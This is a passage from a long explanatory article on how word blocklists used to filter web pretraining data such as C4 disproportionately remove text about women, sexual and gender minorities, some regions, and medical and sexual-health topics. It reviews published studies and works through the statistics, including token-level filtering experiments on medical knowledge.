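Other studies measure how often filters remove text about people from different places, rather than text written in their dialects. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the Shutterstock list removed 1.6 percent of sentences naming men of post-colonial origin, a group in which they include African Americans, and 2.3 percent of sentences naming Western men. Sentences naming women of post-colonial origin were also removed less often than those naming Western women. A filter can therefore remove much of the text written in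 a community's dialect but little of the text about its members.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the sentences mentioning Central Americans that at least one of four filters flagged, the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3 percent. This is not a removal rate, because it leaves out sentences that no filter flagged.

### Blocklists in other languages

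There is even less evidence for languages other than English. Dodge and colleagues' audit of C4 covered only English text, and they warn that many of their analyses might not generalise to other languages. The corpora that Deas and colleagues examined are also predominantly English.

Blocklists may cause similar trouble when a word is harmless in one country but obscene in another that shares the language. In Spain, "coger" is an everyday verb meaning "to take", but in Mexico and Argentina it is a vulgar word for sex. A list written by Mexicans could therefore remove a lot of ordinary text from Spain.

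Lists in other languages have probably been checked less. The successor to the Shutterstock list, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, but only about 500 on average for each language other than English. Its compiler gathered them from existing lists on the web and says native speakers still need to review them.

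## Does it remove text about women and about sexual and gender minorities more often?

A sentence that names a woman is nearly twice as likely to contain a word from the Shutterstock list as a sentence that names a man. Filtering with the list also removes pages that mention a sexual orientation more often than pages that mention a race or an ethnic group. These findings concern the people a text is about, not the dialect of its author. They are hard to interpret because pornographic pages, which the C4 team meant to remove, are full of words for women and sexual orientations.

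### Measuring the link between a word and a deletion

Dodge and colleagues measured how strongly deletion goes with identity words using pointwise mutual information, or PMI. This statistic compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ]

Here *x* means that a document mentions an identity, *y* means that the list deletes the document, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of both. If the two are unrelated, the fraction equals 1 and its logarithm is 0. A positive score means that the list deletes documents that mention the identity more often than other documents, and a negative score means less often.

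Suppose the list deletes 8,000 of a collection's 100,000 documents, and 500 of the 100,000 mention the word "lesbian". If the word were unrelated to deletion, the list would delete about 40 of the 500. Suppose it deletes 200. Then *p*(*x*, *y*) is 0.002, *p*(*x*) is 0.005 and *p*(*y*) is 0.08, so the fraction is 0.002 / 0.0004, or 5. The PMI is the logarithm of 5, which is about 2.3 in base 2.

The fraction is the removal rate for documents with the word, here 40 percent, divided by the removal rate for all documents, here 8 percent. Ranking words by PMI therefore gives the same order as ranking them by removal rate. At C4's overall rate of about 7.5 percent, the fraction can't exceed about 13, and a word would reach that only if the list deleted every document containing it. PMI doesn't depend on how many documents contain the word, so a rare word can have a high score even if the list deletes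 only a few hundred pages that mention it.

Document length can also raise the score, because the long pages that the any-match rule deletes most often are also the most likely to contain any other word. In the earlier collection of 900 pages of 400 words and 100 pages of 5,000 words, where one word in 20,000 is on the list, the list deletes 4 percent of pages. If an unrelated word, such as "trombone", also makes up one word in 20,000 and falls at random, the list deletes 13 percent of the pages that contain it, because most of those pages are long. For a word that makes up one in 500, the figure is only about 5 percent, because such a word also appears on most short pages.

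A positive score therefore does not prove that a word and the list share a subject. Rare words such as "bisexual" also tend to score higher than common words such as "man", even if the list treats their subjects alike. The fairest comparisons are between words that are about equally rare.

### Why sexual orientations rank highest

Dodge and colleagues calculated the score for 22 expressions, each covering several forms of a word. They include "woman", "female", "man" and "male", six expressions for sexual orientation, two for transgender and non-binary people, and others for races, ethnic groups and religions. The highest scores were for "lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual".

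Some of the lower scores are hard to compare with these because the words have other meanings. "Black" and "white" are also colours, and "straight" usually has nothing to do with sexuality. A page about a white sofa counts as a mention of white people, which pulls the score for "white" towards that of an ordinary word. Terms such as "African American" and "Caucasian" don't have this problem, so ambiguity alone probably doesn't explain the contrast between orientation and race.

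"Heterosexual" is among the top five, which suggests that the list tends to remove text about sexual orientation in general, not only text about minorities. But people seldom write "heterosexual" except when comparing straight people with gay or bisexual people, so the text removed is usually about minorities too.

Two kinds of page probably produce the high scores. Pornographic sites use "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual" as labels for their videos, next to many words from the list. Serious writing about sexual orientation also tends to use the word "sex", which is on the list. An article about marriage law may say "same-sex couples" in every paragraph, while one that assumes every couple is a husband and wife doesn't need the phrase.

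Dodge and colleagues read random samples of deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" documents and 36 percent of the "gay" documents to be "non-offensive or non-sexual". Several of these harmless documents were about same-sex relationships, including marriage and dating.

The samples were small, apparently 50 documents for each word, which would mean 11 harmless documents for "lesbian" and 18 for "gay". The true share could therefore be from about 13 to 35 percent for "lesbian" and from 24 to 50 percent for "gay", and the difference between the two words could be chance. The phrase "non-offensive or non-sexual" is also loose. A frank but respectful advice column about sex is sexual but not offensive, so different readers might count it differently.

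Even so, the samples indicate that most of the deleted pages that mention these words are of the kind the C4 team wanted to remove, but a substantial minority are not. The list's precision on these pages is about 78 percent for "lesbian" and 64 percent for "gay".

### Are the identity words themselves on the list?

A blocklist could also remove text about minorities more crudely, by including the words they use for themselves. Under the any-match rule, an entry for "gay" would remove nearly every page that mentions gay people.

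Ramesh, Kumar and KhudaBukhsh (2022), in *Revisiting Queer Minorities in Lexicons*, checked for this in 12 English lists of inappropriate words. They collected 115 terms for sexual and gender minorities from online glossaries and similar pages. Two annotators, one of whom identifies as queer, agreed that 28 were pejorative and 87 were not. The table gives the results for five of the lists, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

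| List | Entries | Non-pejorative terms included (of 87) | Pejorative terms included (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | 403 | 0 | 5 |
| Google profanity words | 451 | 0 | 8 |
| Hatebase | 1,522 | 2 | 8 |
| HurtLex | 5,963 | 6 | 7 |
| CMU | 1,383 | 14 | 13 |

Of the 12 lists, only Shutterstock's and one other contain none of the neutral terms. Across all the lists, "gay" and "queer" appear more often than some words that are plainly insults. The list from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) has more neutral terms than slurs. If the C4 team had chosen that list, it would almost certainly have removed far more text about sexual and gender minorities.

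Autostraddle's *How AI Erases Queer Content*, a popular account of C4's filtering, lists "gay" as an entry on the Shutterstock list. This conflicts with the count by Ramesh and colleagues, who treat "gay" as a neutral term. The writer may have meant a longer phrase containing the word, or a different version of the list. The article also mentions "twink", a slang word for a slim young gay man, and "kinky". Blocking words like these can remove pages by and about gay people even if "gay" itself is not on the list.

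Ramesh and colleagues also tested whether each list covers different minorities consistently. They took one neutral word and one slur each for gay men, lesbians and transgender people. A list loses points if it includes a word for one group but not the matching word for another, or if it includes a neutral word without the corresponding slur. The Shutterstock list scored 89 percent. It contains none of the neutral words, so it must have lost points for including the slurs for only one or two of the three groups.

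Like the slur that Black speakers have reclaimed, some of these words also have friendly uses within the group they refer to. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes a collection of such uses labelled by gender-queer annotators and reports that language models often misclassified them.

Developers can't fix the Shutterstock list by removing neutral identity words, because it contains none. It deletes pages that use those words because of other words on the same pages, especially sexual ones.

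### Women and men named on the web

Dodge and colleagues included "woman" and "man" among their 22 expressions, but the best evidence about women comes from a study of named people. Stranisci and Hardmeier drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from the August 2024 Common Crawl archive. They used a program to find people's names, matched the names to Wikipedia articles, and looked up each person's gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million people, built mainly from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project for structured data.

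The average sample contained about 128,000 mentions. The researchers applied each word list to the sentences with these mentions and counted how many the list would remove.

| People named | Mentions per sample | Removed by Shutterstock list | Removed by Hatebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western men | 85,276 | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Men of post-colonial origin | 15,272 | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Western women | 22,185 | 4.2% | 0.5% |
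| Women of post-colonial origin | 5,292 | 3.0% | 0.9% |

The Shutterstock list removed women's names at 1.8 to 1.9 times the rate of men's, among both Western people and people of post-colonial origin. Each sample had hundreds of removed mentions of Western women, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the gap barely changes the balance between women and men. Women made up 21.5 percent of the mentions before filtering and 21.2 percent afterwards (calculated from the table). Women are scarce in the text mainly because web pages mention them less often to begin with.

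Hatebase, the lexicon of hate speech, removed less than 1 percent of the mentions in every group, with only small differences between women and men. However, some entries on the version used here have little to do with hate. Its most frequent matches include "slave", "blacks" and "dykes", but also "married to", a phrase that is common in biographies, perhaps more so in those of women.

The Shutterstock list's five most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". "Dick" probably comes first because it is also a man's name and the collection consists of sentences about named people. A sentence about Dick Cheney or Philip K. Dick would match. If many of the removed sentences about men matched only because of a name, the gap between women and men in sexual vocabulary is wider than 4.2 against 2.3 percent.

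### The part played by pornographic actors

Stranisci and Hardmeier also looked up the occupations of the people whose mentions the filters removed. For men, the occupations were much the same as in the unfiltered text: actors, writers, politicians and singers. For Western women, the most common occupation among the removed mentions was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common in the unfiltered text. Among women of post-colonial origin, models were prominent in the removed text but not in the unfiltered text.

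This could explain much of the gap. The list removed about 930 mentions of Western women per sample. It would have removed about 510 at the rate for Western men. Roughly 430 mentions of pornographic actresses, or 2 percent of all mentions of Western women, would account for the whole difference. Stranisci and Hardmeier don't report how many there were. Their ranking of occupations combines deletions by both word lists and three toxicity classifiers, so it doesn't describe the Shutterstock list alone.

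A caption on a pornographic site and a news report of a lawsuit may both name the same actress and contain the word "porn", so a person's job doesn't settle whether the deletion was right. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing specific kinds of harmful text is not necessarily bad, but point out that it leaves specific groups of people even less represented.

Two limits of the method affect how far the result extends to C4. It covers only people well known enough to have a Wikipedia article, so it doesn't measure how often filtering removes sentences that mention "a nurse" or "my sister". It also removes single sentences, while C4 deletes whole pages, which may narrow the gap between women and men because many pages name both.

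### Transgender people and the audit of flagged sentences

Few transgender people have Wikipedia articles, so searching for named people is a poor way to find text about them. The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, also searches for gender terms, such as "transgender", and for words that indicate a person's country. It compares the two blocklists with the toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus and with HateBERT, a model trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities.

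The audit's flag rate is the percentage of a group's sentences that a filter marked for removal. The last column of the table shows the sum of the four filters' rates.

| Sentences mentioning | Shutterstock list | Hatebase | Sum of four filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 77.3% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 100.9% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 76.9% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 93.1% |
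| Non-binary people | 66.9% | 5.4% | 91.0% |

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages, like the 99.3 percent for Central Americans, within the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They are so much higher than the 2 to 4 percent for named people because they are not removal rates. The 76.8 percent therefore doesn't mean that the list deletes three quarters of the text about transgender people.

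Such rates can differ between groups even when removal rates are equal, because they also depend on how many sentences the other filters flag. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 sentences and the Shutterstock list flags 200 in each, a removal rate of 2 percent. If the other filters flag 50 more sentences in the first group, the list accounts for 200 of 250 flagged sentences, or 80 percent. If they flag 200 more in the second group, the list accounts for 200 of 400, or 50 percent.

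A group's removal rate is its flag rate multiplied by the share of its sentences that entered the flagged set, but the audit doesn't report that share. The list's flag rate for transgender people is 1.6 times its rate for cisgender people. If sentences about transgender people entered the set at least as often as sentences about cisgender people, their removal rate is also at least 1.6 times as high. That seems likely, but the published figures don't establish it.

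The earlier study allows a rough check for women and men. It found that the list removed women's names at about 1.8 times the rate of men's, while the audit's flag rates differ by a factor of only 1.3. If the two studies are comparable, sentences about women entered the flagged set about 1.4 times as often as sentences about men, and the flag rates understate the gap.

The last column of the table shows another problem. If every sentence in the set triggered at least one of the four filters, the four rates for each group must add up to at least 100 percent. For cisgender people they add up to only 77.3 percent, so at least 22.7 percent of that group's sentences triggered no filter. The rates for men, women and non-binary people also add up to less than 100 percent. Perhaps the team used lower thresholds for the two trained models when selecting the sentences than when calculating the rates.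 Whatever the cause, the rates don't match the description of the set, so the exact percentages are less trustworthy than the direction of the differences between groups.

It is at least plausible that blocklists remove text about these groups more often. The two word lists differ on transgender people. Hatebase flagged text about them less often than text about cisgender people, which Stranisci and colleagues attribute to its lack of slurs against transgender people. The Shutterstock list is mostly sexual terms, and pornographic sites label transgender performers much as they label lesbians. Some of the text flagged in the audit is plainly harmless. One sentence, apparently from a film review, describes a drag queen as a stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera, and the audit's human readers would have kept it.

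### The 99.3 percent for Central Americans

The Shutterstock list's flag rate for Central Americans is the most extreme in the audit, and extreme rates often come from very small samples. The audit had 9,975 sentences for 17 world regions and analysed only regions with at least 50, but it doesn't report how many sentences it had for Central America.

The published percentages imply a minimum number of Central American sentences. Hatebase flagged 0.2 percent of them and HateBERT flagged 0.4 percent, but a single sentence in a group of 50 would already be 2 percent. No total below about 450 fits the percentages for all the systems in the audit, so the figure isn't based on a handful of sentences.

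The result could still come from a handful of websites. The statistical tests treat each sentence as separate evidence, but 450 sentences from one site that repeats the same template provide little more evidence than one sentence. The audit gives 72,659 as both the number of flagged sentences and the number of documents they came from. If both figures are right, each sentence came from a different page, but pages on one site can still be nearly identical. It would also mean that 71 percent of the sampled pages contained a flagged sentence, which seems high, so one of the figures may be a mistake.

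The other results suggest that the sentences about Central America are unusually alike. Llama-Guard, a Meta model that screens what chatbots receive and produce, flagged 95.9 percent of them, against 26.2 percent of sentences about other regions. A rate this high is more likely to come from pornographic pages that use nationalities as labels than from varied text about a region's elections, football and weather. The United Nations counts Mexico as part of Central America, so a site with a "Mexican" category could supply many of the sentences. The Shutterstock list also flagged 82.2 percent of sentences about Eastern Asia, but only 46.4 percent of those about Western Europe.

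This explanation is a guess, but it is easy to test by counting the websites the sentences came from and reading a few sentences from each. Until someone does, the 99.3 percent figure is weak evidence that the list singles out text about Central Americans.

### When does unequal removal mean wrongful removal?

The same objection applies to all these results. If pornography mentions lesbians, transgender people and women more often than other text does, even a perfect pornography filter would remove text that mentions them at a higher rate. An unequal removal rate alone therefore doesn't show that a filter removes non-pornographic text because it mentions these groups.

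In the samples that Dodge and colleagues read, 22 percent of the deleted "lesbian" documents were harmless, so the list isn't a perfect filter. But this figure covers only deleted documents. To tell whether the list is more likely to delete harmless text about lesbians than other harmless text, we also need to know how much of each it kept.

Let *r* be the removal rate for pages that mention a group and *h* the harmless share of the deleted pages. If all the pages that the list keeps are harmless, the share of harmless pages that it deletes is

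*rh* / (1 − *r* + *rh*)

In the invented collection above, the list deleted 200 of the 500 pages that mention "lesbian", so *r* is 0.4. With *h* at 0.22, the list deleted 44 harmless pages and kept 300, so it removed 13 percent of the harmless pages that mention the word. If half of the 8,000 pages deleted from the whole collection were harmless, the list deleted 4,000 of 96,000 harmless pages, or 4 percent. Harmless pages that mention "lesbian" would then be about three times as likely to be deleted as harmless pages in general.

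If the list had deleted only 100 of the 500 pages, the removal rate would still be 20 percent, two and a half times the overall rate, but only 22 of the 422 harmless pages would be lost. That is 5 percent, hardly more than the 4 percent for harmless pages in general. So a large gap in removal rates can occur with a large difference in wrongful deletions or with almost none. Which is true of C4 depends partly on what share of all the pages deleted from it were harmless, and nobody has measured that.

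Researchers often test trained classifiers for bias by replacing "straight" with "gay" in a sentence and checking whether the output changes. This test would find no bias in the Shutterstock list because neither word is on it, even though real pages about gay people contain listed words more often. The inequality comes from the words around the identity term, which the swap leaves unchanged.

A researcher could settle the matter by comparing harmless pages of the same kind and similar length that are about different groups, such as wedding announcements for same-sex and opposite-sex couples from the same newspapers, or biographies of female and male scientists. The pages should come from C4 without the blocklist, and readers should judge whether each is harmless before learning whether the list deleted it. If the list deleted harmless pages about one group more often, pornography couldn't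 be the reason.

A study of this kind need not be large. If the true rates were 13 and 4 percent, about 150 harmless pages for each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 5 and 4 percent, the same chance would require nearly 7,000 pages for each group. As a simpler first step for named people, Stranisci and Hardmeier could recalculate the rates for women and men after excluding pornographic actors and matches on the name Dick.

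Developers could also argue that unequal removal benefits the affected groups. In the first invented example, 156 of the 500 pages that mention "lesbian" are pornographic or offensive, so nearly a third of what an unfiltered model reads about lesbians would come from such pages. With the filter, the model would learn from the 300 harmless pages that remain. On this view, a fairer picture justifies losing the other 44 harmless pages.

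Dodge and colleagues disagree. They argue that deleting harmless pages adds to the stigma on sexual minorities, and that models will work less well on text about people who rarely appear in their training data. The removal is also uneven. The list keeps articles that mention lesbians without mentioning sex but deletes debates on same-sex marriage, so the remaining text may give a model a reasonable picture of lesbian musicians but a poor one of the law on lesbian marriages.

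## Is medical text removed, and does a model trained without it know less medicine?

Medical writing uses some of the same sexual words as pornography, so a blocklist of those words also removes medical pages. Dodge and colleagues sorted the documents deleted from C4 by vocabulary and found groups about medicine and about infant care. They also mention scientific and medical pages among the harmless text that the list removed.

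They don't report how many documents those groups contained, and nobody else appears to have counted the medical text missing from C4. Their sample allows a guess at the order of magnitude. The 34 groups that were not largely sexual contained 69 percent of the documents, an average of about 2 percent each, so a group of average size would represent about 600,000 deleted documents. But k-means often produces groups of very different sizes, so the medical ones may have been several times larger or smaller.

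C4 also kept a lot of medical text. Its 25 largest source websites by token count include the open-access publishers PLOS, Frontiers and Springer, which all publish medical research. The parts of medicine that the list removed depend on which medical words it contains.

### Medical words on the Shutterstock list

*swearWords.json*, a copy of an older version of the list, has about 340 entries. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* counted 403 in a later version. The list has grown, so the version used for C4 probably included most of the words below.

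| Subject | On the older version | Not on the older version |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive anatomy | penis, vagina, vulva, clitoris, genitals, semen | penile, vaginal, testicle, uterus |
| Digestion | anus, anal, rectum, fecal | rectal, feces, faecal, bowel |
| Infant feeding | nipple, nipples | breast, breastfeeding |
| Sexual function | sex, intercourse, ejaculation, orgasm | sexual, erectile, condom |
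| Sexual violence | rape, rapist, incest | assault, abuse |

The third column is less certain for C4 than the second, because the 60 or so later entries may include some of these words. If "sexual" and "sexually" were among them, the list would remove nearly every page about sexually transmitted infections.

The filter matches whole words, so whether it removes a page can depend on the page's grammar or spelling. The older version removes a page that mentions "an infection of the vagina" but keeps one that mentions "a vaginal infection". It also removes an American page about a fecal test for bowel cancer but keeps a British page about a faecal test. Long pages are less likely to avoid removal in this way, because they tend to use several forms of the same word.

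"Sex" probably causes the most medical text to be removed, because researchers routinely record their patients' age and sex and adjust their results for both. The filter can therefore delete a paper about heart disease or broken hips. "Nipple" may explain the group about infant care, since the word also refers to part of a baby's bottle.

The profanity list in Regexp::Common, a widely distributed programming tool, deliberately omits correct anatomical terms, according to Debian's manual page for *Regexp::Common::profanity*. But some other lists block medical words that Shutterstock's does not. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives examples of sentences that commonly used blocklists would catch, including one arguing that a person can be a good Christian in a society where abortion is legal.

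### Web filters and health information in 2002

American schools and libraries had a similar problem two decades earlier. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 required them to block online pornography or risk losing federal funds. By 2002, 73 percent of schools used filters, according to the broadcaster PBS (2002). Meanwhile, in a 2001 survey cited by The Advocate (2002), 44 percent of 15- to 17-year-olds had researched health subjects such as pregnancy, birth control and HIV prevention online.

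*See No Evil* (2002), from the Kaiser Family Foundation (KFF), a health-policy organization, summarizes a study of how the filters affected such searches. The full study, by Caroline Richardson, Paul Resnick and colleagues, appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Imitating a teenager at a computer, the researchers ran 24 searches on health topics and six for pornography, and sorted the results into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and about 1,000 others. They then tested which of these sites seven filtering products blocked at different settings.

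| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

The strictest setting blocked nearly five times as many health sites as the intermediate one, but hardly any more pornography. At the strictest setting, an average product would have blocked about 590 of the health sites and 470 of the pornographic ones. KFF concluded that filters could block pornography without seriously impeding access to health information, as long as schools and libraries avoided the strictest settings.

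The filters blocked sexual-health sites at much higher rates than these averages. PBS reports that at the loosest setting they blocked about 10 percent of the health sites found by searching for "condoms", "safe sex" or "gay", and at a stricter setting 20 to 27 percent. At the strictest setting, they blocked about half of the sexual-health sites, according to The Advocate. The blocked pages included a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page about sexually transmitted diseases and a Food and Drug Administration page about birth control.

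These products sorted websites into categories and let each school or library choose how much to block, whereas C4's any-match rule isn't adjustable. The study therefore can't be used to estimate C4's removal rate, but it does show that a filter can block little health information on average and still block a large share of one part of it.

Blocking a web page also has different consequences from deleting it from a pretraining corpus. Richardson told the Associated Press (2002) that the people least likely to have the internet at home were also at highest risk for some of the medical problems they might look up. A blocked page could leave them without an answer. Deleting a page from the corpus affects all the model's users, but only if the model can't learn the same thing from another page.

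### How many pages does a model need to learn a fact?

A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict the next token. Training on a statement that metformin treats diabetes adjusts the model's parameters so that "metformin" becomes slightly more probable in similar sentences. Training on other text can partly undo this change, so a model seldom learns a fact from one mention and tends to learn facts that appear on many pages.

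In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how a model's accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant documents in its training data. They used a program to identify the people, places and things named in each document of several pretraining corpora. For the question of where Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000.

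Well-documented facts might simply be easier, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They took a sample of questions, removed the relevant documents from C4, and trained a new model on the rest. It answered those questions less accurately than a model trained on all of C4, which indicates that the documents themselves made a difference.

BLOOM's accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. If the same slope held for medical facts, deleting a share of the relevant documents would have these effects:

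| Share of relevant documents deleted | Approximate loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 3 points |
| 90% | 10 points |
| 99% | 20 points |

A word list removes a larger share of pages on some medical topics than on others. Nearly every page that explains a disease of the vulva uses the word "vulva", so the list would remove almost all of them. Many pages about high blood pressure never mention sex, so they would remain and repeat the facts in the pages that were removed. An even loss of 8 percent across medicine would hardly matter for the same reason. On this reasoning, a model trained on C4 should know about as much cardiology as it would have without the list, but noticeably less about sexual and reproductive health.

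The slope is only a rough guide because it comes from trivia questions with short answers, and the true relationship is not a straight line. Kandpal and colleagues also found that larger models did better on rarely mentioned facts, and that giving a model relevant documents when it answers reduces its dependence on training data. A recent model with a search tool would therefore be less affected than BLOOM was.

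### Removing medicine on purpose

No one seems to have tested how C4's blocklist affects medical knowledge, but Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a far more thorough filter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they removed medical text from a pretraining corpus and measured what the resulting models could still do. They wanted to know whether filtering could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, and chose medicine as a stand-in because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities.

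They started from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Their earlier attempts with ordinary FineWeb, which covers the web more broadly, had failed because models of 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on the medical tests even without filtering, so they had little medical knowledge to lose.

The experiment's definition of medicine covers symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs, medical devices, human physiology and diseases. It excludes psychiatry, public health, pregnancy, childcare and casual mentions of body parts. Some text that C4's list removes, such as the pages about infant care, would therefore not have counted as medical.

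#### How the filters identify medical text

Rathi and Radford compared document filtering, which deletes every document that a classifier labels as medical, with token filtering, which targets only the medical words and phrases within each document. The two versions of token filtering are loss masking and token removal. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

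To find medical tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. They applied it to Google's Gemma 2. Other language models then described the features and identified 600 as medical. The researchers labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it with a strength four or more standard deviations above average. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that triggered any of the 600 features, so the method can label the whole phrase "insert the catheter" rather than only "catheter".

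Running this procedure on an entire corpus would have been too expensive, so they ran it on a sample and trained a smaller classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token to tell, for example, whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. On held-out web pages, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.89 out of a maximum of 1.

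The results show why it is hard to remove a subject by deleting documents. The document classifier marked 18 percent of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical, so deleting them removes about as much non-medical text as medical text. Medical tokens were also scattered across the rest of the corpus. Only about 23 percent of documents contained none, and in another 40 percent they made up some of the text but no more than 10 percent.

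Models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2, which Radford helped build, learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English pages.

#### What the models lost

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on either the unfiltered or the filtered text. They first measured each model's loss on medical articles, which is how badly it predicts the next token. They expressed the damage from filtering as a compute slowdown, *C*<sub>f</sub> / *C*<sub>b</sub>, where *C*<sub>f</sub> is the compute used to train a model on filtered text and *C*<sub>b</sub> is the compute a model trained on unfiltered text would need to reach the same loss.

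For the largest models, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, and token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. Both slowdowns increased with model size.

These numbers sound more extreme than the underlying differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as computing increases. The researchers assume that an unfiltered model's loss is proportional to *C*^(−*α*), where *C* is the amount of computing and *α* is a small constant. If filtering multiplies the loss at a given amount of computing by *r*, the slowdown is *r*^(1/*α*). With *α* at 0.1, for example, a loss 1.4 times as high gives a slowdown of about 30-fold, and a loss 2.4 times as high gives more than 6,000-fold.

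The comparison is more intuitive in terms of model size. The researchers increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so computing grew with the square of a model's size. By that rule, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters, and one trained with token removal did about as well as an unfiltered model of only 22 million. The smallest model in the comparison was larger than that, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending a trend beyond the measured range. The gap between 30-fold and several thousand-fold is too wide for this to change which method had the larger effect.

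The largest models also took multiple-choice tests after some further training in answering such questions. The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on the US exam and on the medical part of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

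The two filters differed more when models wrote free-form answers to commonly searched health questions, with token filtering reducing correct answers more than document filtering did. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, judged the answers. Models trained with token filtering answered correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model according to the paper's main text, or as little as a twentieth as often according to a figure caption.

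Many of the wrong answers were fluent. Asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The model trained with document filtering also mentioned food but named the wrong bacteria, and one trained with token filtering gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as the causes. All three filtered models explained the difference between a cold and Covid by giving a temperature for each, apparently because they interpreted "cold" as weather. A model trained on too little medical text may answer with whatever the words suggest in other contexts, rather than leave the facts out.

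#### The cost to biology

A filter aimed at medicine could also reduce a model's knowledge of biology, which shares many of its terms. Rathi and Radford tested this with models of 521 million parameters, filtering between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering predicted biology papers better than models trained with document filtering. This would be expected if removing a whole medical article also removes the biology in it.

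On the multiple-choice tests, the token-filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models did slightly worse in biology than the unfiltered one, and about the same in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects. They learned almost as much about other fields even when the filter had removed most of the medical text. More aggressive filtering, however, worsened the models' predictions on every kind of text.

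#### Teaching the models to decline

A developer might accept a model that knows no medicine if it declined to answer medical questions. Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

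The researchers suggest that a token-filtered model has an easy task because it only needs to separate words it was trained on from words it was not. They tested this by checking whether the models' internal activity distinguished neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Token-filtered models struggled to tell these two subjects apart, though they could distinguish medicine from everything else.

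### What carries over to a blocklist

C4's blocklist has very low recall as a filter for medicine because it misses every medical page without a listed word. A model would learn from those pages most of what it would have learned from the deleted ones. If the list removed 8 percent of medical text evenly, a model would need about 9 percent more training text to get the same amount of medicine. That is a slowdown of about 1.09-fold, compared with the 30-fold slowdown that Rathi and Radford measured for document filtering. Their results don't suggest that C4's list would reduce a model to guessing on a medical exam.

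Two of their other tests also indicate that a model needs only part of the medical text in a corpus to learn a good deal of medicine. In one, they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, because more medical text got through. In the other, they trained models on unfiltered text before turning on the filter. Starting it after 40 percent of training made it about ten times less effective.

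The experiment is more relevant to subjects that the list removes almost completely. If nearly every page about the vulva is missing, a model may answer questions about it as confidently and wrongly as the filtered models answered questions about botulism. The comparison is still imperfect, because those models were trained without any medical text, while a model trained on C4 could draw on what it had read about skin, infections and cancer elsewhere in the body. It would also have read pages that use euphemisms and, if "vaginal" was not on the list, pages that use that word but not "vagina".

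Rathi and Radford's result for biology is no reassurance about blocklists, because it shows what happens outside a filtered field whose boundary was drawn carefully. Nobody drew a boundary around medicine for the Shutterstock list, whereas the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* consists of technical terms that a language model extracted from scientific papers.

The direct test would be to train one model on C4 and another on a version of C4 made without the blocklist, with the same number of tokens for each, and compare them on different branches of medicine. If the loss is concentrated where the list of words suggests, the models should differ on contraception, breastfeeding and diseases of the reproductive organs but hardly differ on heart disease. Small models would probably do too badly on exam questions to show any difference, as Rathi and Radford found with ordinary FineWeb. Measuring how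 well each model predicts articles on these subjects would be more sensitive.

### The missing token for "sex"

T5's tokenizer splits "sex" into "s" and "ex" because its English vocabulary came from the filtered corpus. Google's engineers derived the full vocabulary of 32,000 tokens from a sample of text with ten parts English to one part each of French, German and Romanian. T5 represents each token with its own vector, a list of numbers.

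Such a vocabulary has single tokens for common words and fragments that combine to form rarer ones. Dodge and colleagues note that the vocabulary also lacks the other words on the blocklist.

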